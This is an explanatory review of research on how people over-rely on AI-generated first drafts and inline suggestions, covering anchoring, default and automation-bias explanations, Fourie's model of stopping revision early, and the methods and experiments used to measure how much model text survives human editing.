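# Over-reliance on AI writing suggestions: how AI first drafts shape the final text and what happens to revision

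## Why a first draft can steer the person who edits it

A large language model generates text in reply to a written request. Many people now begin a piece of writing by asking one for an AI draft, a complete text or section that they can use or edit. They read it, change some sentences and submit the result. Over-reliance means keeping more of the model's text than the facts, or the writer's own considered standard, would justify. Psychologists, economists and designers of writing software all study this problem, and all face the difficulty that an edited draft looks much the same whether its editor agreed with it or merely left it alone.

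*Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026), an economist's analysis of AI in scholarly writing, describes a historian with an archive and two possible explanations. One is familiar from the literature. The other is unfamiliar but accounts for an awkward document that the familiar one cannot explain. She asks a model for a draft before putting the problem into her own words, and the model will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation. Suppose she corrects a date, tightens a few paragraphs and sends the piece off. She approved every sentence, but she spent the morning comparing revisions with a finished text instead of building an account from the archive, and the awkward document may never have troubled her. Fourie asks whether the model only saved her labour or also changed her judgment.

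### Where a model enters the writing

Her case is one of several. An inline suggestion is a word, phrase or sentence that a model offers while the person is typing. An AI draft arrives before the person has written much. A machine edit happens when the person finishes a text and then asks the model to improve it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) treats these situations separately. Its randomised trial gave some of 100 essay writers access to a model, and the analysis separates essays that people wrote with some help from essays that the model mostly generated. In a further test, the model edits finished human writing.

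Outside experiments, people mix these uses, and most ask for a full draft when they can choose freely. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, gave participants a general-purpose chat assistant and let them use it however they liked, as long as they used it at least once. At least one complete draft was requested by 91% of those writing a short story and 83% of those writing a product pitch. The time limits, about 20 minutes for the story and 9 for the pitch, probably raised these figures. The figures also include participants who asked for a draft but didn't necessarily submit it.

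### What writers do, and what a draft does for them

The usual account of how people write is the cognitive process theory that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) use it to sort 109 papers on AI writing tools, and they describe its four processes. Planning covers generating ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating means turning that material into linear prose. Reviewing means evaluating the text against the goals and revising it. Monitoring means deciding when to switch among the other three.

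Writers don't follow these steps in a fixed order. Rereading the 1981 paper, Thomson (2026) stresses in *the process of writing* that planning happens mid-sentence and that revision can happen before a word is on the page. Thomson also traces the common idea that writing is thinking partly to that paper. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later rebuilt the theory, adding working memory, motivation and transcription, and no longer treating planning and reviewing as separate processes. Reza and colleagues keep the older version because it lets them see how a person and a machine divide the work.

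In *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988) contrast two ways of producing content. In knowledge telling, the writer searches memory using cues from the assignment and the genre, checks that what comes up is appropriate, and writes it down. On a familiar topic this can produce a sensible, well-formed text. In knowledge transforming, the writer moves back and forth between problems of content (what she believes and whether it is consistent) and problems of rhetoric (what will make the piece work). For example, she may look for an example to strengthen her argument. If the search goes badly enough, she may change her belief, and then she has to change the argument too. The researchers use this process to explain why skilled writers are sometimes surprised by what they have written.

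They tested the distinction by having 36 schoolchildren and six adults think aloud while planning a one-page essay on whether children should be able to choose their school subjects. They rated a plain answer, such as "No, I don't think students should choose", as the lowest level of main point and "The degree of choice should increase with age" as the highest. Older writers reached more sophisticated points and took longer to reach them. Six kinds of planning move, including searching deliberately for a main point and checking whether all the ideas fitted together, could account for the difference in sophistication. Six adults is a small group, and adults differ from ten-year-olds in much besides how they plan, so the study supports the distinction but doesn't establish how much each process matters.

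When a model writes the first draft, it generates the content, organises it and translates it into prose, and if the request was short it also sets most of the goals. The person is left with reviewing, which in Flower and Hayes's sense means judging a text against goals that come out of planning. An editor who skipped the planning can judge the draft only by the standard she brought to the request. Someone who asks a model about school subjects may well receive a main point of the highest level, in better prose than her own, without having done the work she needed to find out whether she believes it.

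A writer who edits a model's text can still revise it critically. Critical revision means changing a draft after testing its claims, structure and reasoning, not just polishing the wording. Research on expertise that Fourie cites suggests that skilled writers are likely to revise the substance of a draft, while novices tend to keep the first version of an idea they manage to get down.

Inline suggestions break up the same processes on a smaller scale. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions with an assistant that proposed text whenever they paused. Evaluating suggestions had taken the place of generating text. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," said one participant, who explained that reading a sentence and deciding whether to agree with it took less effort than coming up with one.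 By contrast, a machine edit leaves planning and translating to the writer and takes over only part of the reviewing, so she can still compare the result with her own text.

### Anchors, defaults and trusted machines

An editor who dislikes a draft could start again, but three well-known tendencies make that less likely.

Anchoring is the tendency of a starting value to pull a later judgment toward it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not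 reduce the effect.

The wheel experiment is a limited guide to the effect of drafts for two reasons. First, a model's draft usually contains some information about its subject, while a spun number contains none about Africa, so moving toward the draft can be sensible. Second, people also anchor on starting points they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1×2×3 up to 8 gave a median answer of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few terms and adjusted too little from there. A writer who begins alone can likewise anchor on her own first paragraph, so the fair comparison is between a text that started from the model's words and one that started from hers.

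Design tasks resemble drafting more closely than number-guessing tasks do. Jansson and Smith found in 1991 that engineers who had seen an example solution reproduced its features, including flaws that the experimenters had explicitly warned them about. Fourie considers this only adjacent evidence because it concerns what people produce after seeing an example, not how they rank alternatives.

The default effect is the tendency to keep a ready-made option because replacing it takes effort. Research that Fourie draws on found that automatic enrolment raised participation in American retirement plans by tens of percentage points, and that defaults shifted choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation across 58 studies. Defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, so writers who know what they want to argue should be the least affected. Some writers describe AI suggestions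 as defaults. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," one participant told Bhat and colleagues, and another would leave a suggestion in if they agreed with it.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checking that would have shown it to be wrong. People may check less carefully when they oversee a generally reliable system than when they work out the answer themselves. Fourie argues that good prose makes this worse because it has few visible mistakes to slow the reader down, and the real error may be a premise that the text never marks as uncertain. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues thought the vocabulary made the suggestions sound like the work of someone who had researched the topic, and said "that's why I kinda started believing in it."

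People can keep bad output without any of these biases, though. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, define over-reliance as following AI advice where one's own independent judgment would have done better, and they show that a fully rational person will sometimes do exactly that. Let the reward for a right answer be γ, the penalty for a wrong one β, and the effort of working it out alone λ. If the machine is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the person does best to accept the machine's answer whenever

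P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

For example, with a reward and a penalty of 1 each and an effort cost of 0.2, the last term is 0.1, and someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will accept the answer of a machine that is right only 70% of the time. The gap narrows as the stakes grow or the effort shrinks, and it disappears only when the effort cost is zero. So a person can meet one half of the definition of over-reliance without meeting the other. This person relies on the machine more than the facts justify, but she may have nothing to regret by her own standard, which counts her time.

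### Fourie's prediction about stopping early

Fourie proposes that an AI draft serves as both an anchor and a default for the person editing it. The claim is specific enough to be proved wrong.

It is a reference point, first of all. An author who is unsure how good a version of her argument is will judge it partly by its resemblance to the draft she read first. Fourie writes the quality she perceives in version *i* as

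perceived quality = true quality + α × (similarity to the first draft) + random error.

The weight α rises with the editor's uncertainty, and Fourie conjectures that it also rises as her judgment gets weaker. If the draft gives the standard account of a subject, she rates every later version higher for sounding like it, without realizing she is doing so.

Faster drafting lets a writer try more versions, but the same bonus distorts how she ranks them. In Fourie's example, an author with forty hours, who needs seven to write a serious reformulation and one to check it, can examine five. If a model cuts the seven hours to one, she can examine twenty. The extra versions eventually do harm if two strong conditions hold: the bonus is large enough to lift the standard account above every original one, and the standard account is worse on average. More versions then raise the odds that a standard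 one enters the set and wins. The theory Fourie adapts also suggests that reference points can help, because it is often easier to say which of two things is better than to value either alone.

The draft is also a default. Before AI models, a writer who made no effort had no manuscript, unless she paid someone else to write it. Fourie writes that "the blank page was a commitment device that nobody had to design." Now a writer can get a plausible manuscript without effort, and the hard thinking goes into rejecting it. That effort is immediate, while the reward, a better argument, comes later, and people tend to give immediate effort too much weight. Suppose another attempt takes effort *e* and should improve the text by an amount worth Δq. A patient author continues as long as Δq is greater than *e*. A present-biased author multiplies the later gain by a factor β below 1 (a different β from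 the penalty above) and continues only while β × Δq is greater than *e*.

Suppose each attempt at revision takes one hour, and the next three attempts would bring improvements worth 3, 1.5 and 0.8 hours. A patient author makes two more attempts. An author with a β of one half values the same improvements at 1.5, 0.75 and 0.4 hours, and makes only one. Fourie predicts that writers who start from an AI draft will likewise stop revising earlier than their own patient standard would have them stop.

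Fourie uses a patient standard for comparison because, as he acknowledges, someone who already has a good draft that took her no effort should search less for a better one. The next attempt has to beat a decent text, so its expected gain is smaller, and past some point more revision wastes time. The theory of rational search therefore predicts fewer revisions after an AI draft, and a drop alone is not evidence of bias. Only a drop larger than the theory predicts would be, and measuring that excess requires finding out what the writer would have wanted if she had not been facing the immediate effort of revising. Fourie says that neither part of the prediction has been tested on scholars.

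### Reading a text that stayed close to its draft

There are three possible explanations for a final text that closely resembles the AI draft. The writer may have kept the draft because it was good. Revising it may have taken more effort than the likely improvement was worth. Or the draft may have influenced her judgment, so that she rated it and similar text more highly than she otherwise would have. Present bias falls between the last two explanations, because the writer does save effort but gives that saving too much weight. Measuring the overlap between the draft and the final text can't distinguish these explanations, so a study has to be designed to do so.

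The most basic requirement is a comparison group that writes without AI. Jo and Raghavan had one in both of their experiments, with 200 story writers and 400 pitch writers. This group shows what people write from their own starting points. If their texts are also close to the model's draft, the closeness of an edited text to that draft is weak evidence that the draft steered the editor. If their texts are not close to it, the difference between the groups measures the effect of access to the model but doesn't show why access had that effect.

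Researchers can also plant errors in a draft. If a writer keeps a false statement, that rules out the first explanation, merit, for at least that sentence. It remains unclear whether she missed the error or thought checking wasn't worth the effort.

Changing incentives can help test whether people keep a draft to save effort. If they do, they should keep less of it when the work pays better, whereas payment did not reduce the anchoring effect in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Holstein and colleagues paid some of their 180 participants a bonus for answering correctly without the AI on items where its confidence was low, and over-reliance fell. However, the task was labelling distorted photographs, which is very different from writing. In Jo and Raghavan's writing experiments, participants who competed for a bonus on originality copied less AI text word for word into their final versions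 than those whose bonus depended on technical quality. Their texts were still less varied than those of people who wrote alone. The drop in copying suggests that staying close to the AI text was partly a choice. The remaining similarity may mean that the AI text influenced the writers' judgment, or that the bonus was too small to justify the extra work. The originality bonus also changed what the writers were aiming for, as well as how much effort was worthwhile, so the experiment cannot isolate the role of effort.

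The remaining design, like the wheel, uses chance to decide which draft each person gets. Bhat and colleagues analyse 1,291 sessions from an experiment of this type with inline suggestions, in which 423 people wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, 406 with one that opposed it and 462 with none. Random assignment balances the writers' prior opinions across the groups, so those opinions cannot explain why finished texts would lean the same way as the assistant. Draft quality cannot explain it either, provided the competing drafts are equally good. Laziness still could, because keeping either draft is easier than replacing it. To separate effort from judgment, an experimenter would have to combine the two designs by assigning different drafts at random and also varying the pay for careful revision. If better pay closes a gap between the groups, the gap was due to effort. A gap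 that remains under generous pay is the best evidence that the draft influenced the writers' judgment.

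## Measuring how much of an AI draft survives

All of these experiments need to measure how close the final text stays to the AI draft. Researchers count edits, look for shared strings of words, use a language model to compare the meanings of the two texts, or ask the writer. These methods can give very different results for the same edit. Suppose a model drafts "The camera is light and easy to carry on long trips" for a product pitch, and the writer changes it to "The camera is light and fits in a coat pocket."

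### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Counted in words, the distance for the camera sentence is six, because everything after "and" changes. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives 6/11, or 0.55, and puts short and long documents on the same scale. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) calls this an edit ratio and uses it to grade how much a model's edits changed a human's text. The same calculation works when a person edits a model's text.

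The measure overstates the change when text is moved. "On long trips the camera is light and easy to carry" has the same words as the draft, with three moved to the front. It also scores 0.55, because edit distance counts both deleting the three words and inserting them again. A writer who swaps two long paragraphs can therefore seem to have rewritten the page. Translation researchers who study post-editing, which means revising a text that a machine wrote first, often use a variant that allows for moved blocks, called translation edit rate (TER).

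People sometimes use edit distance to measure editing effort. Devatine and Abraham (2024) tested this in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* by timing four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 model-written answers, with a reliable reference answer at hand. Edit distance had a correlation of 0.68 with editing time. Translation Edit Rate (TER) had a correlation of only 0.42, even though it accounts for moved text. A measure based on data compression had the highest correlation, 0.71. It counts roughly how many new phrases are needed to describe the final text, given the draft. Its correlation rose to 0.81 when the calculation also included the reference answer, from which the experts could paste.

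Edit distance accounts for a little under half of the variation in editing time, and editing time is a rough measure of how much thought the editor gave the text. If an expert studies an answer for five minutes and finds nothing wrong, the edit distance is zero.

### Tracing word sequences

Many writers go back to the model several times, so there may be no single draft to measure from. Jo and Raghavan therefore compare the final text with everything the model wrote during the session. They cut the final text into overlapping sequences of *n* words, called n-grams, and look for each one in the model's replies. If they find it, they check the prompt that led to the earliest reply containing it. A sequence that the user had already typed there counts as the user's own. Adoption is then

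adoption = (sequences traceable to the model) / (all sequences in the final text).

The edited camera sentence has eight three-word sequences. Three of them ("The camera is", "camera is light" and "is light and") also appear in the draft, so adoption is 3/8, or 0.375. If the user's prompt had been "Say that the camera is light", the first two would count as her own words and adoption would fall to 1/8, or 0.125.

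The score depends on the length of the sequences, *n*. Jo and Raghavan used ten words for short stories but three for product pitches, because ten words would be nearly a tenth of a pitch and a small change would hide a good deal of copying. At ten words, the camera sentence scores zero. Short sequences, however, also match phrases that anyone might write, such as "the camera is". An alternative version counts the words inside matching stretches instead of the sequences, and it gives the camera sentence 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Changing *n* barely altered how participants compared with one another, with correlations of at least 0.94 for stories and 0.89 for pitches. The choice of *n* is therefore fairly harmless when comparing writers within one study, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to read 0.375 as "37.5% of this text came from AI".

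The choice of denominator can matter even more. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) examines a real form that a professional filled in by working from a system's draft. The completed form shared 26% of its ten-word sequences with the blank form because both contained the same questions and instructions. Without that boilerplate, 20.5% of the professional's answer text matched the system's, but only 7.9% of the system's answer text survived, presumably because the system wrote far more than the professional submitted. Adoption, as used here, refers to the 20.5%, while the lower figure reflects how much of the draft the professional discarded. None of the system's pricing answers survived, but this isn't evidence that the professional distrusted the system, which had left placeholders there for a human decision.

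*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) calculates separate scores for short phrases, long chunks and reordered text, and takes the highest, to catch reuse that a single kind of matching would miss. Software that offers suggestions can also log which ones the writer accepts. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) uses such logs to estimate the share of the final draft that came from accepted suggestions, but warns that this undercounts suggested ideas that the writer paraphrases or retypes.

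None of the word-based measures detects paraphrase. If the writer had replaced the camera sentence with "It weighs little and travels well," the draft's whole idea would survive, but adoption and the edit ratio would both indicate almost no use of the draft. Adoption would be zero because none of the new sentence's four three-word sequences occurs in the draft, and the edit ratio would be 0.91.

### Comparing meanings

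An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning or style. Researchers compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Jo and Raghavan used embeddings to check their word-based score. They split the final text into sentences or similar spans and counted a span as the model's if its similarity to any span in the model's replies was at least 0.85, again excluding anything that matched the user's prompt. This method can catch a paraphrase, though whether "It weighs little and travels well" would reach 0.85 depends on the embedding model. The two kinds of score agreed closely in their data, probably because people who took a lot from the model mostly pasted it.

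Similarity figures need a baseline from people who wrote without AI. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) compared students' essays with the chatbot replies they had received. Average similarity was 0.552 for students with unlimited access and 0.444 for those limited to three prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant with eight students in each group. The eight students who wrote without the chatbot had no replies to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the similarity in either group was due to the essay topic alone. The limited group's chatbot also gave only short, general guidance, so there was less text for their essays to resemble.

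Embeddings also handle the word "not" poorly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.86 and the negation 0.95. Of the nine models in this example, eight scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally. The models did better on a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, but still scored the negation higher than the paraphrase about 23% of the time.

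An editor who checks a claim, finds it false and inserts "not" has revised the draft critically, but by this measure the draft has barely changed. Counting edits or comparing word sequences would also show little change, because she added only one word.

### Asking the writer

One way to measure AI's contribution to a text is to ask the writer. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people remember whether AI helped them. In the study, 184 people came up with short ideas for solving problems and then wrote a sentence about each idea, with a chatbot's help at either stage, both or neither. About a week later, participants saw their sentences again and said whether the idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI support. They were right about the idea 65.8% of the time and about the wording 72.8% of the time.

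People's accuracy about where the idea came from depended heavily on how the work had been divided. It was an estimated 92.4% when they had done everything themselves and 79.3% when they had used the chatbot for both the idea and the sentence. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, accuracy fell to 37.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. They also overestimated how well they had done.

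This means self-reports can't be relied on to catch AI ideas that writers have put in their own words, which word matching also misses. The test was fairly severe, though, because it used single sentences after a week's delay. Writers who are asked right after finishing an essay may remember more.

### An experiment with four measures

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, combined several of these measures and included the baseline needed for similarity scores. They recruited 54 people online and excluded seven for using outside AI tools, which left 47. Everyone read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which Bob waits for his old friend Jimmy, now a policeman, who realises that Bob is wanted.

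Participants then did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. The analytical task asked whether Bob was wise to keep the appointment, and its suggestion was a complete paragraph answering the question. The creative task asked for the final scene from Jimmy's point of view, and its suggestion was a five-step outline with a note on what to focus on. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with a suggestion.

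The researchers scored every response against the suggestion for its task, including responses by people who had never seen it. Those unassisted responses show how much similarity comes from the story and the question alone. Lexical overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The structural score compares words tagged by part of speech, the semantic score is an embedding similarity, and the sentiment score is based on whether sentences match in being positive, negative or neutral. Each table cell gives the average without the suggestion and then with it, and an asterisk marks the differences they counted as significant.

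| Measure | Both tasks | Analysis, full answer | Scene, outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 0.093 → 0.108* | 0.104 → 0.128* | 0.082 → 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.025 → 0.042* | 0.035 → 0.061* | 0.015 → 0.021 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.642 → 0.676 | 0.670 → 0.707 | 0.615 → 0.643 |
| Sentiment match | 0.040 → 0.092* | 0.070 → 0.147* | 0.011 → 0.036* |

Seeing a suggestion made people's writing more like it in wording, structure and tone. Semantic similarity also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. People who had not seen the suggestion for a task still averaged 0.642 on this measure, so a high embedding score alone does not show that a suggestion influenced the writer. The shifts in wording are small in absolute terms, and the overall result for lexical overlap is at the usual significance threshold (p = 0.050). The researchers call their tests exploratory.

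The full answer had a larger measured effect on the final text than the outline did. This doesn't establish that outlines are safer, because the full answer came with an analysis and the outline with a story scene, where people may have more room to go their own way. The measures are also poor at detecting direction, which is mostly what an outline supplies. Of the 47 participants, 37 said they had used the suggestion, and 22 of those had been writing the scene. About half the participants had help with each task, so nearly everyone who saw the outline said they used it, although it left little trace in their wording.

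Welzel and Vincent say that they measured adoption, not over-reliance. They count any alignment with the suggestion as adoption, even if the text can't be traced to it. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy and planted no errors, and they did not score the responses for quality. A participant who moved toward the suggested paragraph may have written a better answer because of it. They also tried out an editor that shows writers their similarity scores as they type.

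### What the scores leave out

Better text comparison can't fix the basic problem that people who contributed different amounts can leave the same prompt and document. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, describe two people whose prompts and final documents are identical. One worked out the claims herself and asked a model to polish them. The other got both the claims and the prompt from an earlier conversation with a model and pasted them in. Any method that uses only the prompt and the document must give both people the same score. If the first person's contribution is *c* and the second's is zero, that score is wrong by at least *c*/2 for one of them. Jo and Raghavan's rule about prompts has the same weakness, because it credits the user with whatever she typed or pasted into the prompt.

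Amin and colleagues recommend records of the writing process, such as revision histories. In *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) logged the keystrokes, pastes and ChatGPT conversations of 77 students as they wrote an essay. Their Human Contribution Ratio is the share of the final words that the student typed. A student who writes 300 words, has ChatGPT polish them and replaces her text with the 300-word result scores zero, as does one who pastes in a ready-made essay. The researchers therefore added a Human Edit Ratio, which is the share of all the words added or deleted during writing that were not pasted from ChatGPT. The first student typed 300 words, deleted 300 and pasted 300, so she scores 600/900, or 0.67. The student who pasted in a ready-made essay still scores zero.

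Jelson and colleagues reviewed the recorded sessions and found that the two ratios, even together, gave a misleading picture of some students. One student took ideas from ChatGPT's response to the assignment and then wrote the essay alone, but the ratios placed this student among the most independent writers. Another had ChatGPT write the draft, made small style changes and adopted the position ChatGPT had picked from the three on offer. The ratios grouped this student with those who had shared the work with ChatGPT fairly evenly. The researchers considered this case worrying but added that the student may have genuinely agreed with the position.

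No similarity score or count of keystrokes can settle whether a writer read, weighed and agreed with what she kept.

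## Experiments with complete AI drafts

### Two experiments from 2023

Some of the earliest evidence on how people use complete AI drafts comes from a productivity experiment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave several hundred professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. On average, this group took 40% less time than the others. Its work also received higher grades from experienced people in the same occupations, who didn't know which writers had used ChatGPT.

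Most participants changed the draft very little. In Noy and Zhang's working paper of March 2023, 68% of the group given ChatGPT reported submitting its first output unedited. The later version, with 453 participants instead of 444, replaces that figure with 33%, and another 53% said they had edited before submitting. The recorded editing times differ much less between the two versions. In the working paper, the whole ChatGPT group stayed active for an average of 3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text. In the later version, those who said they had edited averaged 3.3 minutes, with most active for two minutes or less. Much of their editing was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence.

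Light editing may have been sensible rather than a sign of over-reliance, because further editing brought no benefit that the graders could see. Grades did not rise with editing time, and the submitted texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. The tasks called for clear, fairly generic prose and did not depend on precise facts or knowledge of a particular company.

A smaller test in the same experiment started with participants' own text instead of ChatGPT's. After the second task, the researchers showed some of the ChatGPT group what they had written for the first task and let them improve it with ChatGPT. Only 19% replaced it with ChatGPT's version, 17% used ChatGPT to edit it, and the remaining 64% did neither. People may tend to keep the draft they start with, whether it is their own or a machine's, as the default effect would predict. But these participants had already finished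 their work and may just have wanted to leave.

A second early experiment, at the Boston Consulting Group, first appeared as a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. One of its tasks came close to the planted-error design. Consultants had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that contained crucial extra details. GPT-4, given all the materials, tended to choose the wrong brand. In the published version, 84.5% of consultants working without AI chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and a short course in prompting. Yet the recommendations of the two AI groups scored higher for coherence, at 6.9 and 7.3, against 5.9 for the group without AI.

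The company's platform logged every prompt and reply, so a researcher could calculate how much of the model's text people retained. But retaining the same amount could be wise in one half of this experiment and a mistake in the other. On product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had access to it scored 30 to 34% higher than those who didn't.

### Drafts that writers asked for themselves

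Jo and Raghavan followed the editing much more closely, saving each participant's text every five seconds along with the whole conversation with the assistant, which ran on GPT-5 mini. The 200 story writers outlined for up to five minutes without AI, then produced 250 to 350 words each. The 400 pitch writers had 100 to 125 words to sell a digital camera, using a list of its features.

Both studies had a two-by-two design with four groups of equal size. Random assignment determined whether participants had the assistant and, separately, whether they wrote for originality or technical quality. The originality groups expected a limited number of bonuses to go to the most original entries. The quality groups expected a bonus for anyone who met a published standard. For the pitch, that meant $2 for full marks on information and communication and $1 for a slightly lower score. The researchers actually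 paid everyone the same small bonus, but only well after the writing was over, so this could not have affected the texts.

The researchers were mainly interested in homogenisation, which means texts by different people becoming more alike. For each text *i* in a group of *n*, they averaged its similarity *S* to all the others:

average similarity of text *i* = (sum of *S*(*i*, *j*) over every other text *j*) / (*n* − 1).

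They then compared the group averages, using seven embedding models and several word-based measures for *S*. This comparison tests whether access to the assistant made people's texts more similar to each other, rather than how close each text stayed to its own draft.

Most participants requested complete drafts, and these were very similar. Many of the stories opened with some version of "I woke up in". Participants then changed the drafts a good deal, and the first drafts were 43% more alike than the final texts, averaged over the embedding measures. The final texts were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone in 19 of 28 tests, one for each combination of embedding model, reward and study. Jo and Raghavan preregistered the tests on final texts, but the comparison with first drafts was exploratory, so the 43% describes only these participants.

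The table below combines the two comparisons for one of the embedding models. The first two columns of figures show how much more similar the AI groups' texts were than those of people who wrote alone for the same reward. The last column shows the share of that extra similarity that remained after editing, with a 95% margin of error.

| Task and reward | First AI drafts | Final texts | Share that survived |
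|---|---|---|---|
| Story, originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% ± 18 |
| Story, quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% ± 19 |
| Pitch, originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% ± 23 |
| Pitch, quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% ± 21 |

In three of the four groups, writers removed more than two-thirds of the extra similarity. Writers rewarded for the quality of their pitches kept about two-thirds of it. The margins of error are wide, and for the stories, the results under the two rewards are hard to tell apart. For the pitches, when similarity was measured with five other embedding models, 15 to 31% of the extra similarity remained under the originality reward and 42 to 62% under the quality reward.

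In the stories, writers seem to have changed the wording more than the underlying features. Several word-based measures showed that the first drafts were more alike than unaided stories. By the final version that difference had almost disappeared, but the embedding measures still showed one. Jo and Raghavan infer that the narrative structure and style stayed more uniform. That is plausible, although an embedding mixes meaning with style, so it can't show which of them stayed uniform. In the pitches, the word-based measures also showed a lasting difference, perhaps because a fixed list of features and a 125-word limit left little room for rephrasing.

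The first draft may not account for all the remaining similarity. Of the story writers' 357 requests, 30% were for full drafts and 38% were for edits, such as condensing or restructuring a passage. When one model edits many people's stories, its edits can also make them more alike. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect of access came from the first draft and how much came from the assistant's later help.

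### What the originality reward changed

The reward for originality had most of its effect after the first draft. First drafts resembled one another about as much under one reward as under the other. In the story study, the two AI groups began to diverge about 12 minutes into the session, when many people had already moved from requesting drafts to editing them.

In a planned test, the final pitches written with AI were significantly more varied when writers were rewarded for originality than when they were rewarded for quality, on six of the seven embedding measures. Stories differed in the same direction on most measures, but the differences were not significant with 50 people in each group. AI-assisted texts were significantly more similar to each other than unaided texts in 12 of 14 tests under the quality reward, but in only 7 of 14 under the originality reward.

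Putting more effort into prompts did little to increase variety. Story writers competing on originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts than those writing for quality, without a matching gain in variety. Pitch writers competing on originality put hardly any extra effort into prompting, yet their pitches became much more varied. Jo and Raghavan conclude that much of the recovered variety came from people's own edits. Texts written for originality scored somewhat lower on technical quality, but this does not explain the variety, because the originality pitches were still more varied than quality pitches with the same score.

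Most people kept either a lot of the assistant's text or very little. The reward for originality shifted people toward keeping little, and for pitches, median adoption (the share of the final text traceable to the assistant) fell from 0.87 to 0.67. Story writers with below-median adoption produced stories about as varied as those of people who had no assistant, while the stories of those above the median were more alike.

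All the analysis of adoption was exploratory, and participants chose how much of the draft to keep. A writer with a strong idea for a story might discard more of the draft and also write something unusual, without one causing the other. Low adopters did try the assistant, making nearly three requests each in the story study, and they were more likely than high adopters to ask for a full draft. Some disliked its output. One participant's strategy was "To ignore it almost completely. I felt it was too easy."

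People with more experience of writing with AI adopted more of its text. On a scale from 0 to 4, high adopters rated their experience at 1.84 in the story study and 2.14 in the pitch study, against 1.26 and 1.68 for low adopters. The experienced users' prompts were no more sophisticated than anyone else's. The link between experience and adoption is also exploratory, and because the survey came after the writing, people who had just relied on the assistant may have rated their experience higher. Still, it gives some reason not to assume that practice with these tools teaches people to revise more.

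### Getting back to one's own style

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied writing for occasions where people care about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Each participant picked six of eight occasions and wrote two of the pieces without AI. For the other four, participants listed the details they wanted to include, a model turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft for at least two minutes to make it sound like them.

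The researchers compared the texts using an embedding model trained to recognise authors. They first tested several such models on the unaided pieces. When given one piece by a participant, the best model ranked the same participant's other piece first among 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

When participants rated personal style as most important, editing raised the drafts' similarity to their own unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69, closing about two-fifths of the gap between the two scores. The edited text was still closer to the model's style, and to other people's edited drafts, than to the writer's own unaided writing. The edits were still personal, because they brought the text closer to the editor's own style than to that of other participants.

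The participants rated the edited texts and the pieces they had written alone as equally representative of their style. Their ratings of the drafts and edited texts correlated only weakly with measured similarity (0.24).

One possible reason is that people miss many signs of machine style. Many people now associate em dashes with AI, yet participants removed only 23% of the 254 in the drafts. Words such as "exploring" and "guiding" appeared 20 to 50 times each in the drafts and at most once in the unaided pieces, but participants cut each word only about twice. In one set of vows, the writer changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and "quick wit" to "love", and left almost everything else alone. These edits did not bring the vows measurably closer to the writer's own style.

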